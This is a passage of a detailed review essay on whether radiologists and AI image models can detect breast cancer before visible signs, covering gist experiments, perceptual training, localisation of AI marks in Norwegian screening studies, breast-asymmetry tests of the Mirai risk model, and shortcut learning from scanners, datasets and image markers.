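Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested what radiologists take in before they have time to search. The "gist" is the overall impression people get from a glance, as when they recognise a beach without noticing any particular object on it. The team recruited 23 certified breast readers (21 radiologists and two breast physicians) at a 2017 conference.

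Each reader saw 200 mammograms, each showing one breast from above. A cross appeared for half a second, then the mammogram for half a second, then a white shape the size of the breast, which stopped the eye from processing the image further. The reader then moved a slider between 0 (certainly normal) and 100 (certainly abnormal), without learning whether the answer was right.

There were five categories of 40 images each. One category was normal mammograms from women who were still free of cancer two years later. The table shows how well the readers distinguished the other four categories from these normal mammograms.

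| Category | Median AUC against normal images | Readers above 0.5 (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer visible on the image | 0.813 | 23 |
| Two years before diagnosis, sign visible in hindsight | 0.648 | 21 |
| Healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other breast | 0.642 | 22 |
| Two years before diagnosis, no visible sign | 0.555 | 20 |

The last row matters most here. With 40 images in each group, there are 1,600 pairs, and the median reader gave the higher score to the image with the future cancer in 888 of them, compared with 800 expected from guessing. The best reader had an AUC of 0.674 and the worst 0.450. Although 20 of the 23 readers did better than guessing, the effect is far too small to help any individual woman.

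That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the readers judged the same 80 images. If the 40 future cancers happened to look slightly odd for a reason unrelated to cancer, nearly every reader would score above chance. Brennan and colleagues found no significant difference in breast density between the groups, and the result held after they removed the two images with the highest scores. Karla Evans and Jeremy Wolfe, who both worked on that study, had a similar result in a 2019 study. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, put the AUC for images without visible abnormalities at 0.54 to 0.6 across the two studies.

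These images had no visible sign in the sense that nobody could point to one, but Brennan and colleagues do not describe an informed review that established this, so a few may have contained a minimal sign. If the result is right, radiologists can get information from an image without being able to point to a sign. A cancer can therefore be called visually occult when no radiologist can point to it, but calling it "beyond human perception" implies that no information reaches the radiologist's eye, which is much harder to establish.

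The readers may not have perceived a tumour. They did better on the healthy breast of a woman with cancer than on the breast that would develop one, which suggests that they responded partly to the kind of tissue in which cancers grow. Their scores also did not depend on the later lesion's size or its distance from the centre of the screen, and both should have mattered if they had glimpsed it by luck. In an earlier experiment that Brennan and colleagues describe, radiologists rated mammograms correctly more often than chance but could not mark where the abnormality was. Software that gives both breasts of a future patient a raised score, as Lunit's did in Norway, may be using some of the same information. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, a later paper, is consistent with this because it links these impressions to the kind of texture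 measurements used in radiomics.

Radiologists may discard this impression once they start searching. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2021), 19 radiologists read the same 60 cases twice, once in half a second and once in the usual way. Their average AUC was 0.771 for the half-second readings and 0.895 for the normal ones. For the cancers, the two scores had almost no correlation (0.012), and multiplying them raised the AUC by about 3% on average.

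In a second experiment, Gandomkar and colleagues added radiologists' glance scores to the output of a deep-learning detection model. The model alone had an AUC of 0.79, which rose to 0.88 with the averaged scores of 53 radiologists. So the radiologists' first impressions contained information that the model had not extracted. But the test set held only 20 cancers, and averaging 53 radiologists is impractical in a clinic. With one radiologist's scores, the gain was about 3%, and for 19 of the 53 radiologists there was no gain.

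### Whether people can learn the signs

Radiologists rarely find out that a scan they read as normal came from a patient who later developed cancer, whereas a network gets this feedback in training. Radiologists may therefore be unable to see some signs only because nobody has trained them to.

Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, trained people in much the same way as a neural network. In the main experiment, 14 volunteers with no medical background looked at mammograms and decided whether each showed cancer. They heard a sound when they were right and nothing when they were wrong. Nobody explained what a tumour looks like. The cancer-free mammograms were difficult because they showed benign findings suspicious enough that doctors had called the women back.

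All 14 volunteers reached the target, a d′ of at least 1.35 in three consecutive blocks of 48 images. They needed 25 blocks on average, and the slowest needed 39. They also did well on images not used in training. As they improved, they made fewer small eye movements, and these landed closer to the lesion. In a second experiment, volunteers who saw the lesion's outline after each answer needed about a third fewer blocks.

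The 14 participants are those who persisted in the main experiment. Three others dropped out, and Hegdé reports that everyone who left the study was below the target at the time. The cancers appeared as masses and calcium specks, which are among the easiest signs to recognise. The experiment shows that feedback alone can teach people a visible pattern, but it cannot show that they can learn an occult one.

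In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 untrained people nine sessions of 720 mammograms each, with feedback on whether each was normal or abnormal. Some of the abnormal images had no visible lesion, because they showed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer or a breast one to six years before the cancer appeared. Average d′ across all the images rose from 0.27 to 0.38, a change that could have been due to chance. The team then analysed separately the nine people whose scores had risen during training. This group improved significantly on the test images, including those without a lesion, but most of the gain had disappeared 7 to 10 days later.

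Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans conclude that current networks do not match human expertise on images without a visible lesion, but their results support this only in part. On those test images, one version of their comparison network performed at chance (AUC 0.505), while a second version, which also used maps of suspicious patches, reached 0.683. The nine learners' d′ of 0.57 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, so they performed about as well as the better network.

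None of these volunteers learned a sign that AI had discovered. The clearest example of people doing so comes from eye medicine. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports that a network can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.93, although clinicians knew of no difference to look for. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues worked out which features such a network used and taught them to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists identified sex no better than chance or than 31 non-experts, but afterwards they did much better.

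Teaching thus made visible a sign that no expert had been able to see. It is not known whether this would work for occult cancer. Researchers can only teach a sign that they can display, and REDMOD does not show them where the sign is. They could still try Hegdé's method and show radiologists prediagnostic scans with feedback as the only instruction.

### Blurring the image for people and networks

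A network that outperforms radiologists might use the same signs more efficiently or use different ones. *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening* (2020) raised this question after finding that blurring mammograms made two networks less accurate. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested people and networks on the same blurred mammograms. If a reader, human or network, does worse when blurring removes a detail, the reader was using that detail.

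Ten radiologists read 720 examinations at nine levels of sharpness, from untouched to a blur that removed detail finer than about 4 mm on the breast. Each radiologist saw each examination only once, at a random level, so that memory of a sharper version could not help. The networks scored every examination at every level. To fill the gaps in the radiologists' data, the team modelled the chance that a reader calls a breast malignant as

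σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

where σ converts any number into a probability, b is a baseline for the type of lesion, μ reflects the individual case, ν reflects the reader's habits, and γ is the effect of the blur on that type of lesion. Makino and colleagues compared γ for radiologists and networks, and also how well each still separated cancers from other cases.

Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse at detecting microcalcifications, as expected for such small specks. For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses and distortions, it had almost no effect on the radiologists but clearly made the networks worse. This difference disappeared when the team analyzed all lesions together.

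The team also had seven radiologists mark the most suspicious areas in 120 of the examinations. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marks reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks were therefore using fine detail scattered across the breast, in places the radiologists had not found suspicious.

The blurring experiment cannot show whether that detail comes from real biology, such as a change in tissue texture that accompanies cancer, or from the way a machine records or sharpens an image. If it comes from the machine, the score may change between hospitals even when the patient has not changed.

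The result also does not show that the extra detail made the networks better. Networks that Makino and colleagues trained on blurred images separated soft-tissue cancers about as well as the original networks had. The original networks used fine detail because it was available, but the coarser signs would have been enough. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) stress this distinction between sufficient and necessary mechanisms in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. The sample was also small, with about 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions, and these cancers were already present, so the result may not apply to images taken years earlier.

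Raat and Evans ran the reverse experiment. They filtered broad patterns out of mammograms, brightened what was left, and had 34 radiologists glance at the images. On images taken up to three years before diagnosis, the mildest filter raised the AUC by 0.13 and a stronger one raised it by 0.11, but neither the filter between those two nor the strongest one helped. The experiment should be repeated, because the results were uneven and came from only 20 prediagnostic images.

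The result suggests that radiologists use fine detail, but it need not contradict Makino and colleagues. The mildest filter removed only patterns that repeat fewer than about five times over the height of the image, with repeats several centimetres apart on a real breast, so most of what Raat and Evans call fine detail would survive Makino's strongest blur. People may therefore pick up early signs from medium-sized patterns and still ignore the finest ones that networks use.

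### A fair test of "radiologists cannot see it"

The images should come from people later diagnosed with cancer and from healthy people of similar age and breast density, scanned on the same machines. Radiologists should first read the images blind, with as much time and as many earlier images as they have at work. They should also give ratings, so that researchers can compare their performance with the software's at the same false-alarm rate.

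The comparison then has to be made cancer by cancer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that software with higher sensitivity does not necessarily find every cancer that radiologists find. If software flags 73% of cancers and a radiologist flags 39%, the share that only the software finds could be from 34% to 61%.

The cancers that every reader missed should then go to an informed review, in which reviewers see each cancer's location marked on the image. Reviewers should also receive healthy images with marked spots, without knowing which marks are real, so that researchers can measure how often hindsight alone leads reviewers to report a "minimal sign".

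The last step is to give radiologists a chance to learn the signs. In 2021, Raat and colleagues proposed a stack of 100 mammograms without visible lesions, half of them from women who would develop cancer within three years. Readers would know the proportion, take as long as they liked and get feedback after each answer. A hundred images would be enough for practice but too few to establish whether a reader can detect the signs. With 50 future cancers and 50 controls, a reader who scores an AUC of exactly 0.5 could still have a true AUC of about 0.6. Narrowing that margin of error to 0.04 would take scans from about 400 people who later developed cancer, more prediagnostic scans than the REDMOD team had in total, and as many controls.

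## Tests of where in the image the signal lies

The signal behind a high mammogram score should lie where the tumour later appears if it comes from an early tumour, but may be spread across both breasts if it comes from the kind of tissue in which cancers grow. Mammograms are well suited to testing this because detection software marks suspicious spots and the other breast can serve as a comparison. Researchers have also replaced part of the image to see how the score changes, and drawn heat maps of the areas that influenced it.

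### Marks four years before diagnosis

Two earlier studies had found raised AI scores two and four years before a breast cancer diagnosis, but neither checked whether the software had marked the right place. Martiniussen and colleagues checked this in a June 2026 study of 130,031 screening examinations from Østfold Hospital in Norway. They scored the examinations with the Lunit model and with an in-house model that the Norwegian Computing Center had developed without mammograms from Østfold county. They counted a score as high if it was in the top 10% of all examinations.

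The examinations included those of 281 women with a screen-detected cancer and two earlier screenings, about four and two years before diagnosis. The team selected the women with high scores at both earlier screenings. Two breast radiologists then reviewed each woman's three mammograms, located the cancer, using ultrasound or MRI if necessary, and checked whether a mark lay inside its boundary. Each row of the table is a subset of the row above, and the percentages are shares of all 281 women.

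| | Lunit model | In-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancer and two earlier screenings | 281 | 281 |
| High score at both earlier screenings | 43 (15%) | 47 (17%) |
| Mark at the cancer site in at least one view, four years ahead | 26 (9%) | 27 (10%) |
| Reviewers classified that site as true negative | 13 (5%) | 15 (5%) |

The 61% and 57% quoted earlier for correct marks are shares of the women whom the Lunit model flagged twice (26 of 43 and 27 of 47). They exclude the 238 women it did not flag twice, so reading 61% as the share of cancers that the software located four years early overstates the result more than sixfold.

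The 9% probably understates what the model can locate at four years. A woman with a high score and a correct mark at the first screening is not counted if her score was lower at the second. The women who remain may also have unusually slow-growing cancers, since the software rated their mammograms as suspicious for years before a radiologist recalled them.

The last row slightly overstates how often the reviewers saw nothing. They recorded no mammographic feature at only 10 of the Lunit sites and 13 of the in-house ones, so at a few "true negative" sites they presumably saw something they considered normal. Both reviewers also came from within the programme, which Martiniussen and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the classification.

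The Lunit model's marks became more accurate as diagnosis approached, which is the pattern a growing lesion would produce. Among the 43 women, the mark was in the right place for 61% four years before diagnosis, 81% two years before and 98% at diagnosis. It was correct in both views for 42%, 61% and 86% at those times. A match in both views is stronger evidence, because overlapping tissue usually looks suspicious from only one angle.

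Some marks will have hit the right place by chance. If the software placed a single mark at random, and the mark covered a twentieth of the breast, it would land on a given spot one time in 20. The actual chance rate is higher, because the software can place several marks and tends to place them on glandular tissue, where most cancers also start. Chance is still unlikely to explain a rate of 61%. Researchers could measure how many hits are due to chance by comparing each woman's marks with the cancer sites of other women in the study.

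Interval cancers are a harder test because many grow fast and may not have existed at the last screening. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, used ScreenPoint's Transpara on Norwegian screening mammograms taken a median of 14 months before an interval cancer was diagnosed. Of 305 such cancers, 122 had the highest score of 10, and four radiologists reviewed 120 of these. Transpara had marked the cancer site in 93, or 30% of all 305. The reviewers classified 37 of these sites as true negative and found no feature in 24, or 8% of the 305.

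The software correctly marked only 26 of the 120 interval cancers in both views, compared with 100 of 126 screen-detected cancers. Koch and colleagues doubt that radiologists would recall a woman for a subtle finding in one view. Their reviewers could also see the software's marks while classifying the images, which may have led them to notice faint findings they would otherwise have overlooked.

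### High scores with the mark in the wrong place

For 17 of the 43 women in the June study, the Lunit model gave a high score four years ahead but did not mark the cancer site. The reviewers saw nothing there in any of them. By the screening two years later, the model was marking the right place in at least nine of the 17. In those women, something other than the visible tumour site had raised the earlier score.

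The simplest explanation is that these were false alarms in women who happened to develop cancer later. Martiniussen and colleagues do not report how often healthy women had high scores at two screenings in a row. The rate would be about 1% if the two scores were unrelated and would approach 10% if the same women scored high every time. The 17 women are 6% of the 281, so coincidence could account for anywhere from a few of the cases to all of them.

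Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, reviewed 120 such false alarms from the same hospital. Both models had placed these mammograms in the top 5%, but the women had no breast cancer diagnosis in the following six years. In 72% of the mammograms, the Lunit model had marked only calcifications, most of them amorphous (too small or hazy to have a clear shape). None of the marks was on a spiculated mass (a lump with lines radiating from it), the most common finding in a comparison group of 120 cancers.

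Earlier images helped the radiologists dismiss these findings. They rated 93% of the mammograms as normal when they had earlier ones for comparison and 58% when they did not. The software had no access to earlier images, so specks that stay unchanged for years could give the same woman a high score at every screening.

Benign changes such as clusters of calcifications can raise the risk of later cancer, so the software could correctly flag a woman as likely to develop cancer but mark the wrong place. A biopsy of the marked spot would probably be benign and could falsely reassure both doctor and patient.

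### Signals in the opposite breast

*Predicting Breast Cancer Risk Using Radiomics Features of Mammography Images* explains that a woman's breasts share her inherited gene variants and exposure to oestrogen. When cancer develops in one breast, the other is usually free of it, so any signal in the healthy breast has to come from general risk. The review *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk* describes an early test by Kallenberg and colleagues, who trained and tested a network only on the healthy breasts of women with cancer in the other breast and on matched controls. The network reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.57 on two databases. General risk is therefore visible in the image, but the signal is weak. In the larger Norwegian cohort described earlier, about a fifth of the excess score four years ahead was common to both breasts.

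In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2024), most of them Lunit employees, suggest that their risk model identifies high-risk women by tissue patterns rather than by early tumours. In support, they show mammograms from women whose scores rose in both breasts before a cancer appeared in one. But these are selected examples, and the training labels recorded only whether a woman developed cancer, not in which breast, so training would have done little to keep the healthy breast's score low. Park and colleagues concede that it is difficult to separate predicting a cancer from detecting its first signs.

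The opposite approach is to have the software predict which breast will develop cancer. A woman's general risk is the same for both breasts, so any success must come from a difference between them. In *SideAge-RiskNet*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate a woman's age from each breast separately, using women with no recorded breast cancer. A second network combined the two estimated ages with other features of the images. For women who developed cancer in one breast within five years, it predicted the side with an AUC of 0.73 on mammograms from Emory University and 0.83 on a small set from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles.

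Most of that came from the images themselves, since the AUCs without the age estimates were 0.72 and 0.79. On the Emory images, the breast that later developed cancer looked older than the other by about an eighth of a standard deviation, a difference far too small to be useful for an individual woman. The study counts any cancer diagnosed more than 30 days after the mammogram and does not break down its results for which breast developed cancer by time to diagnosis. Some of the tumours may already have been plainly visible, so the AUCs are weak evidence of detection years ahead.

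### Replacing one breast with a mirror image

A more direct test is to change part of the image and run the model again, as in the audit of Sybil that erased lung nodules. The main difficulty is that the score may change only because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data.

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, applied the idea to the risk model Mirai almost by accident. They wanted to run Mirai on public collections that contained only one breast per woman, so they used a mirror image as the other breast. Mirai scored all of these examinations as low risk. They then replaced one breast in complete examinations with a mirror image of the other, and the scores were again consistently low, even when the mirrored breast had a lesion that needed follow-up. Mirroring preserves density and lesions and removes only the difference between the two sides, so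 Mirai's high scores seem to depend on that difference. However, perfect symmetry never occurs in real mammograms and may itself have distorted the scores.

The team built AsymMirai to measure how much the difference between the breasts explains. It keeps Mirai's image encoder, which turns each view into a grid of numbers. In place of Mirai's later stages, it subtracts one breast's grid from the other's, point by point, and finds the window, covering one twenty-fifth of the view, where they differ most. The risk score is the average of the largest differences in the two kinds of view. A radiologist can check the window, because the score comes directly from it.

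The table compares the AUCs of the two models in the original study and in the later tests by Ding and colleagues.

| Test images | Years ahead | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emory, Donnelly and colleagues | 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| | 5 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Emory, Ding and colleagues | 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | 5 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Cedars-Sinai, Ding and colleagues | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| | 5 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

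In the original test, AsymMirai kept 0.16 of Mirai's 0.21 advantage over guessing at five years, or about three quarters. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, it kept about 60% of the advantage on the Emory images and under a quarter at Cedars-Sinai, though the Cedars-Sinai figure is imprecise because it comes from only 248 examinations. Ding and colleagues also excluded cancers diagnosed in the first 30 days, many of which would have been visible and would have made one breast look different from the other. Mirai clearly uses local differences between the breasts, but the three-quarters estimate probably overstates their contribution.

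The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.70 in the original study, so they shared about half of their variation. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that Mirai's later stages can use other information, and that they cannot explain Mirai's decision when the two models disagree.

AsymMirai had a three-year AUC of 0.92 among women whose window stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. Only 5 of these 549 women developed cancer, so the result is much weaker than it looks. The team had expected a stable window to mean that the model was repeatedly selecting the same abnormality before the tumour developed, but most of these women had breasts that changed little. In four of the five who developed cancer, the window was on or next to the place where a biopsy later confirmed it. This fits the team's expectation, but four cases are too few to establish it.

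The windows also revealed mistakes. Poor positioning of one breast, a breast implant visible in only one view, and benign calcifications produced large differences in women who did not develop cancer.

### Heat maps

Most networks have no built-in mark, so researchers often add a heat map afterwards. The usual method, Grad-CAM, works on one of the network's late layers, which holds a set of coarse maps A₁, A₂ and so on. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The method calculates how much the score would rise if map k rose slightly, and averages this over the map to get a weight αₖ. The heat at each point is

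max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

so an area looks hot if it contains patterns that push the score up. The result is blurry, because the late layers divide the whole image into only a few hundred cells. A hot area also shows only that the network used something there. It does not show that the tissue was abnormal.

Liu, Azizpour and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Inherent Risk and Early Cancer Signs*, trained the same network three times on Swedish screening mammograms, changing only the examples labeled as cancer, and compared the results using heat maps. For the "cancer signs" network, these examples were images of the affected breast taken within a year of diagnosis. For the "inherent risk" network, they were earlier images of that breast and images of the opposite one. The third network learned from all of them. The cancer signs network produced small hot spots over tumour-like patterns, while the inherent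 risk network produced broad warm areas in the middle of the breast.

The maps thus differ as one would expect if the networks had learned different things. But the one-year dividing line was arbitrary, and an image from 18 months before diagnosis may contain a faint tumour, so the inherent risk network may have learned some early signs too.

Other heat-map results are less informative about early cancer. In *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (2026), a risk model's attention was 8 to 12 times as dense inside the tumour area as in the surrounding breast. Clinicians had drawn the boxes marking the tumours, so at least some of the tumours were probably visible. Donnelly and colleagues consider heat maps added after training unreliable and say they do not suit Mirai's unusual design.

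A heat map also explains only one image at a time. In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that recur across many women. They cut 72,268 mammograms into small squares, ran them through Mirai's encoder and grouped the squares with similar outputs. They then fitted a simple model to predict five-year cancer risk from the share of each breast in each group.

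The groups linked to higher risk contained dense tissue, line patterns resembling distortion, and scattered calcium specks with no suspicious cluster. Some consisted mostly of biopsy clips or skin markers, which are traces of earlier medical care. Denser breasts had more high-risk squares, and the women whose images supplied them were about three years older on average. Jia and colleagues removed visible cancers from the validation and test images, so these patterns seem to reflect general risk more than tumours. However, their simple model replaced Mirai's later stages, so the results show what information the encoder passes on but not how much of it Mirai uses.

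### Which cancers had high scores a year earlier

The type of tumour offers indirect evidence. A slow-growing cancer is more likely than a fast-growing one to have been present a year before diagnosis, so software that detects early tumours should give higher scores to mammograms from that time if the cancer is slow-growing. *From pixels to pathology* (Zhang, Elabeid and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 1,509 American women who had a biopsy in 2021, of whom 508 had cancer. It used scores from a commercial risk model, ProFound AI Risk, for each woman's mammogram from the year before.

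The score distinguished women with cancer from women with a benign biopsy with an AUC of 0.62. This is weak evidence of an early sign, because the model uses age and the women with cancer were older on average (67 against 56). If ages in each group were roughly normally distributed, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.74.

Among the 508 women with cancer, the earlier score averaged 0.73 for grade 1 tumours, 0.70 for grade 2 and 0.62 for grade 3, which usually grows fastest. Invasive lobular cancers, which spread through the tissue in thin lines, averaged 0.90, compared with 0.66 for ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model may pick up subtle signs of low-grade cancer a year before doctors find it.

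The women with lobular cancer were older, and the differences shrank when the researchers adjusted for age, density and tumour type. After adjustment, the gaps between grade 3 and grade 1 cancers (p = 0.068) and between lobular and in situ cancers (p = 0.136) could have been due to chance. The researchers also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. The trend by grade would be expected from early detection, but an effect of age on the score could produce much of it.

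The June study from Norway cannot settle the matter because the team did not report the grades of the cancers that neither model flagged. Only 10 of the 53 invasive cancers that at least one model had flagged twice were grade 3.

### How much looks like a lesion

The balance between signal from a lesion and signal from general risk depends on the time between the mammogram and the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues tested their networks on mammograms taken at different times before diagnosis. For cancers diagnosed between one month and one year after the mammogram, the cancer signs network had an AUC of 0.71 and the inherent risk network 0.62. For cancers diagnosed more than five years later, the inherent risk network did better, with an AUC of 0.61 against 0.56. Its performance was about the same at every interval, as expected if it responds to lasting traits of the tissue.

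The best estimate for detection models at four years comes from the marks in Norway. About three in five women with persistently high scores had a mark where the cancer later grew, so their scores seem to be responses to a lesion. Some of these marks were in the right place by chance, and others may have been on benign changes in which a cancer later developed. The high scores of the other two in five reflect a mixture of general risk and false alarms, which the study cannot separate.

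Risk models rely more on the tissue as a whole. Differences between the two breasts account for a quarter to three quarters of Mirai's five-year advantage over guessing, depending on the test images, and some of those differences are benign. The small signal that remains beyond five years seems to reflect mostly general risk.

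## How a network can score well without seeing cancer

A network can give an image a high score because of an early tumour, a benign change or high-risk tissue in the patient's body. It can also do so because of something outside the body, such as the type of scanner or a mark that a technician left on the image. If that feature is correlated with the diagnosis in the study data, the network can use it as a shortcut and get good results without detecting any disease.

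### A rule that reads only the hospital

Suppose researchers collect scans from 1,000 people with cancer and 1,000 without. Hospital A is a cancer centre, so it supplies 900 of the cancer scans but only 100 of the controls. Hospital B supplies the other 100 cancer scans and 900 controls. The hospitals use different machines, so their scans look slightly different.

A rule that flags every scan from hospital A, regardless of what else the image shows, catches 900 of the 1,000 cancers and clears 900 of the 1,000 controls, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The AUC is the share of the 1,000,000 possible cancer-control pairs that the rule ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. In 810,000 pairs, the cancer comes from A and the control from B, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 10,000, the cancer comes from B and the control from A, so it ranks them incorrectly. In the other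 180,000, both scans come from the same hospital and tie. The AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

The rule flags everyone in hospital A and no one in hospital B, so its AUC within each hospital is 0.5, and it can't help doctors at either one tell which patients have cancer.

Developers usually test a network on a random part of the scans held back from training. This doesn't reveal the problem, because the held-back scans have the same nine-to-one split, so the rule scores 90% on them too.

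Training does not discourage a network from relying on features unrelated to cancer. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that the network receives only images and labels, with no instruction on how to get from one to the other. It tends to use whatever feature is easier to learn or less noisy. The real sign of early cancer is faint at best, while the difference between two scanners may affect every pixel. Kooi gives an extreme case in which one manufacturer's machines supply all the images of a disease and another's supply all the normal ones. The network can reach perfect accuracy in training but only 50% on a test set where half the images in each group come from each manufacturer.

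In these examples, the way researchers gathered the data created the link between machine and disease. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes such links from those that exist regardless of how the data were gathered. In any hospital, women whom doctors send for extra mammograms because of a lump have cancer more often than women at routine screening. A network that recognises the extra mammograms is using a real link, but it adds nothing to what the referring doctor already suspected.

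### Four cues in screening mammograms

In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023), Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues looked for shortcuts in a detection model they trained themselves, with funding from the company Whiterabbit AI. They used 120,112 examinations from Washington University in St. Louis and 16,693 from OPTIMAM, a British collection that deliberately includes many cancers. In the test sets, 0.9% of the American screening examinations and 31.4% of the British ones showed cancer.

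The team examined four cues: the view markers printed on the image, the country the data came from, the type of examination, and the scanner model. For each cue, they checked whether cancer was more common with some values and whether the model gave those images higher scores. They also trained separate networks to identify the cue from the image, to find out whether the image contained that information.

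View markers are labels beside the breast that give the side and the angle. In the American data, 2.6% of images without a marker came from a breast with cancer, compared with 1.2% of images with one. The team erased the breasts from the images, leaving only the markers, and trained a network to predict cancer from what remained. It reached an AUC of 0.691 on the American examinations and 0.542 on the British ones. Based on the American image counts, the presence or absence of a marker would give an AUC of only about 0.59, so the network may also have used the wording of the markers or the number of images in the examination. Its American AUC was higher than that of any of the three commercial systems on the Swedish mammograms taken five to six years before diagnosis. The team removed everything outside the breast before training any further models.

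The country had a larger effect. On the American and British test sets together, the model had an AUC of 0.945, but it had only 0.838 on the American set and 0.892 on the British one. Tsue and colleagues call this the AUC paradox. The combined AUC can be higher than both because it also depends on pairs of women from different countries. Only 22% of the pairs compared women from the same country. In 77%, the model had to rank a British cancer above an American normal examination, because most of the cancers were British and most of the healthy women were American. It could do this by recognising which country the image came from, and a network trained to recognise the country had an AUC of 0.954.

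By a rough calculation from the published figures, the model must have ranked a British cancer above an American normal examination about 98% of the time, but an American cancer above a British normal one only about 61% of the time.

To weaken the shortcut, the team drew cancers and normal examinations equally from the two countries during training. For the next model they also dropped all diagnostic examinations, the extra mammograms that doctors order to investigate a suspicion. The table gives the AUCs.

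| Test set | Original model | Countries balanced | Countries balanced, screening images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries, screening | 0.945 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| American screening | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| British screening | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| American diagnostic | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.809 |

Each change worsened the combined figure but improved the figure for each country's screening examinations. A developer who looked only at the first row would have kept the model that performed worst of the three on screening examinations. The American test set had just 102 screening cancers and the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the improvement there is uncertain.

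The last column is surprising because the model improved on American screening examinations even though dropping the diagnostic examinations removed about three quarters of the American cancers from training. Diagnostic examinations showed cancer more than ten times as often as screening ones (10.2% against 0.9%). The balanced model had an AUC of 0.903 on the two kinds together but about 0.86 on each alone, so it had apparently learned partly to tell the two kinds apart. Dropping the diagnostic examinations made the model worse on them, which is acceptable for a screening tool.

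The team could not remove the fourth cue, the scanner model. A network could tell the two scanner models apart almost perfectly (AUC 0.978). In both countries, cancer was more common on images from the newer scanner, and the cancer model tended to give those images higher scores. The test set had only 14 American cancers from the older scanner, too few to balance the two. The combined AUC was not inflated in this case, so comparing it with the AUCs of the subgroups would not have revealed the problem.

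A simulation by Tsue and colleagues shows that the paradox needs only a difference in cancer rate between two datasets and a shift in the scores of one. They created two sets of scores, each with an AUC of 0.7. One set had 20% cancers and the other had 80%. When they shifted all the scores in the 80% set upward, the merged set had an AUC of 0.85. Shifting the 20% set upward instead brings the merged AUC below 0.7.

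*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (July 2026) reports a similar problem with other data. The researchers trained a model on a screening cohort called NLBSD, then added two public collections with many abnormal cases to the training data. Each addition lowered the AUC on the screening test set, although more data usually helps, and the loss grew with the number of sources. A network could tell the three collections apart almost perfectly, even after identical processing.

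### Drains, arrows and ink

Researchers had found the same fault in other kinds of images years before. In 2018 Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. According to Tsue and colleagues, the networks could identify the hospital system and even the department an X-ray came from, and failed to generalise to three outside sites. Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) write in *Detecting Spurious Correlations with Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* that the networks had picked up on a metal token visible on the images.

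Chest drains are the example with the clearest numbers. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube to let the trapped air out, and the tube shows on later X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.77 on those without one, which come from the patients who still need a diagnosis.

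In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different training collection. Two students labelled X-rays until they had 300 collapsed lungs with drains, and the team tested the network on sets with and without drains, using the same number of controls. The AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without, and on X-rays from a second collection it was 0.81 and 0.66. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports similar results for several newer models, which learn from images paired with text.

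During the pandemic, many teams trained networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined models trained on positive and negative images from separate sources, as in the hospital example but with a split of 100 to 0. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters marking left and right, whose style differed between sources, and arrows found only in the source of the positive images. The edges of the image and the outline of the heart also influenced the models, probably because the patients had been positioned differently.

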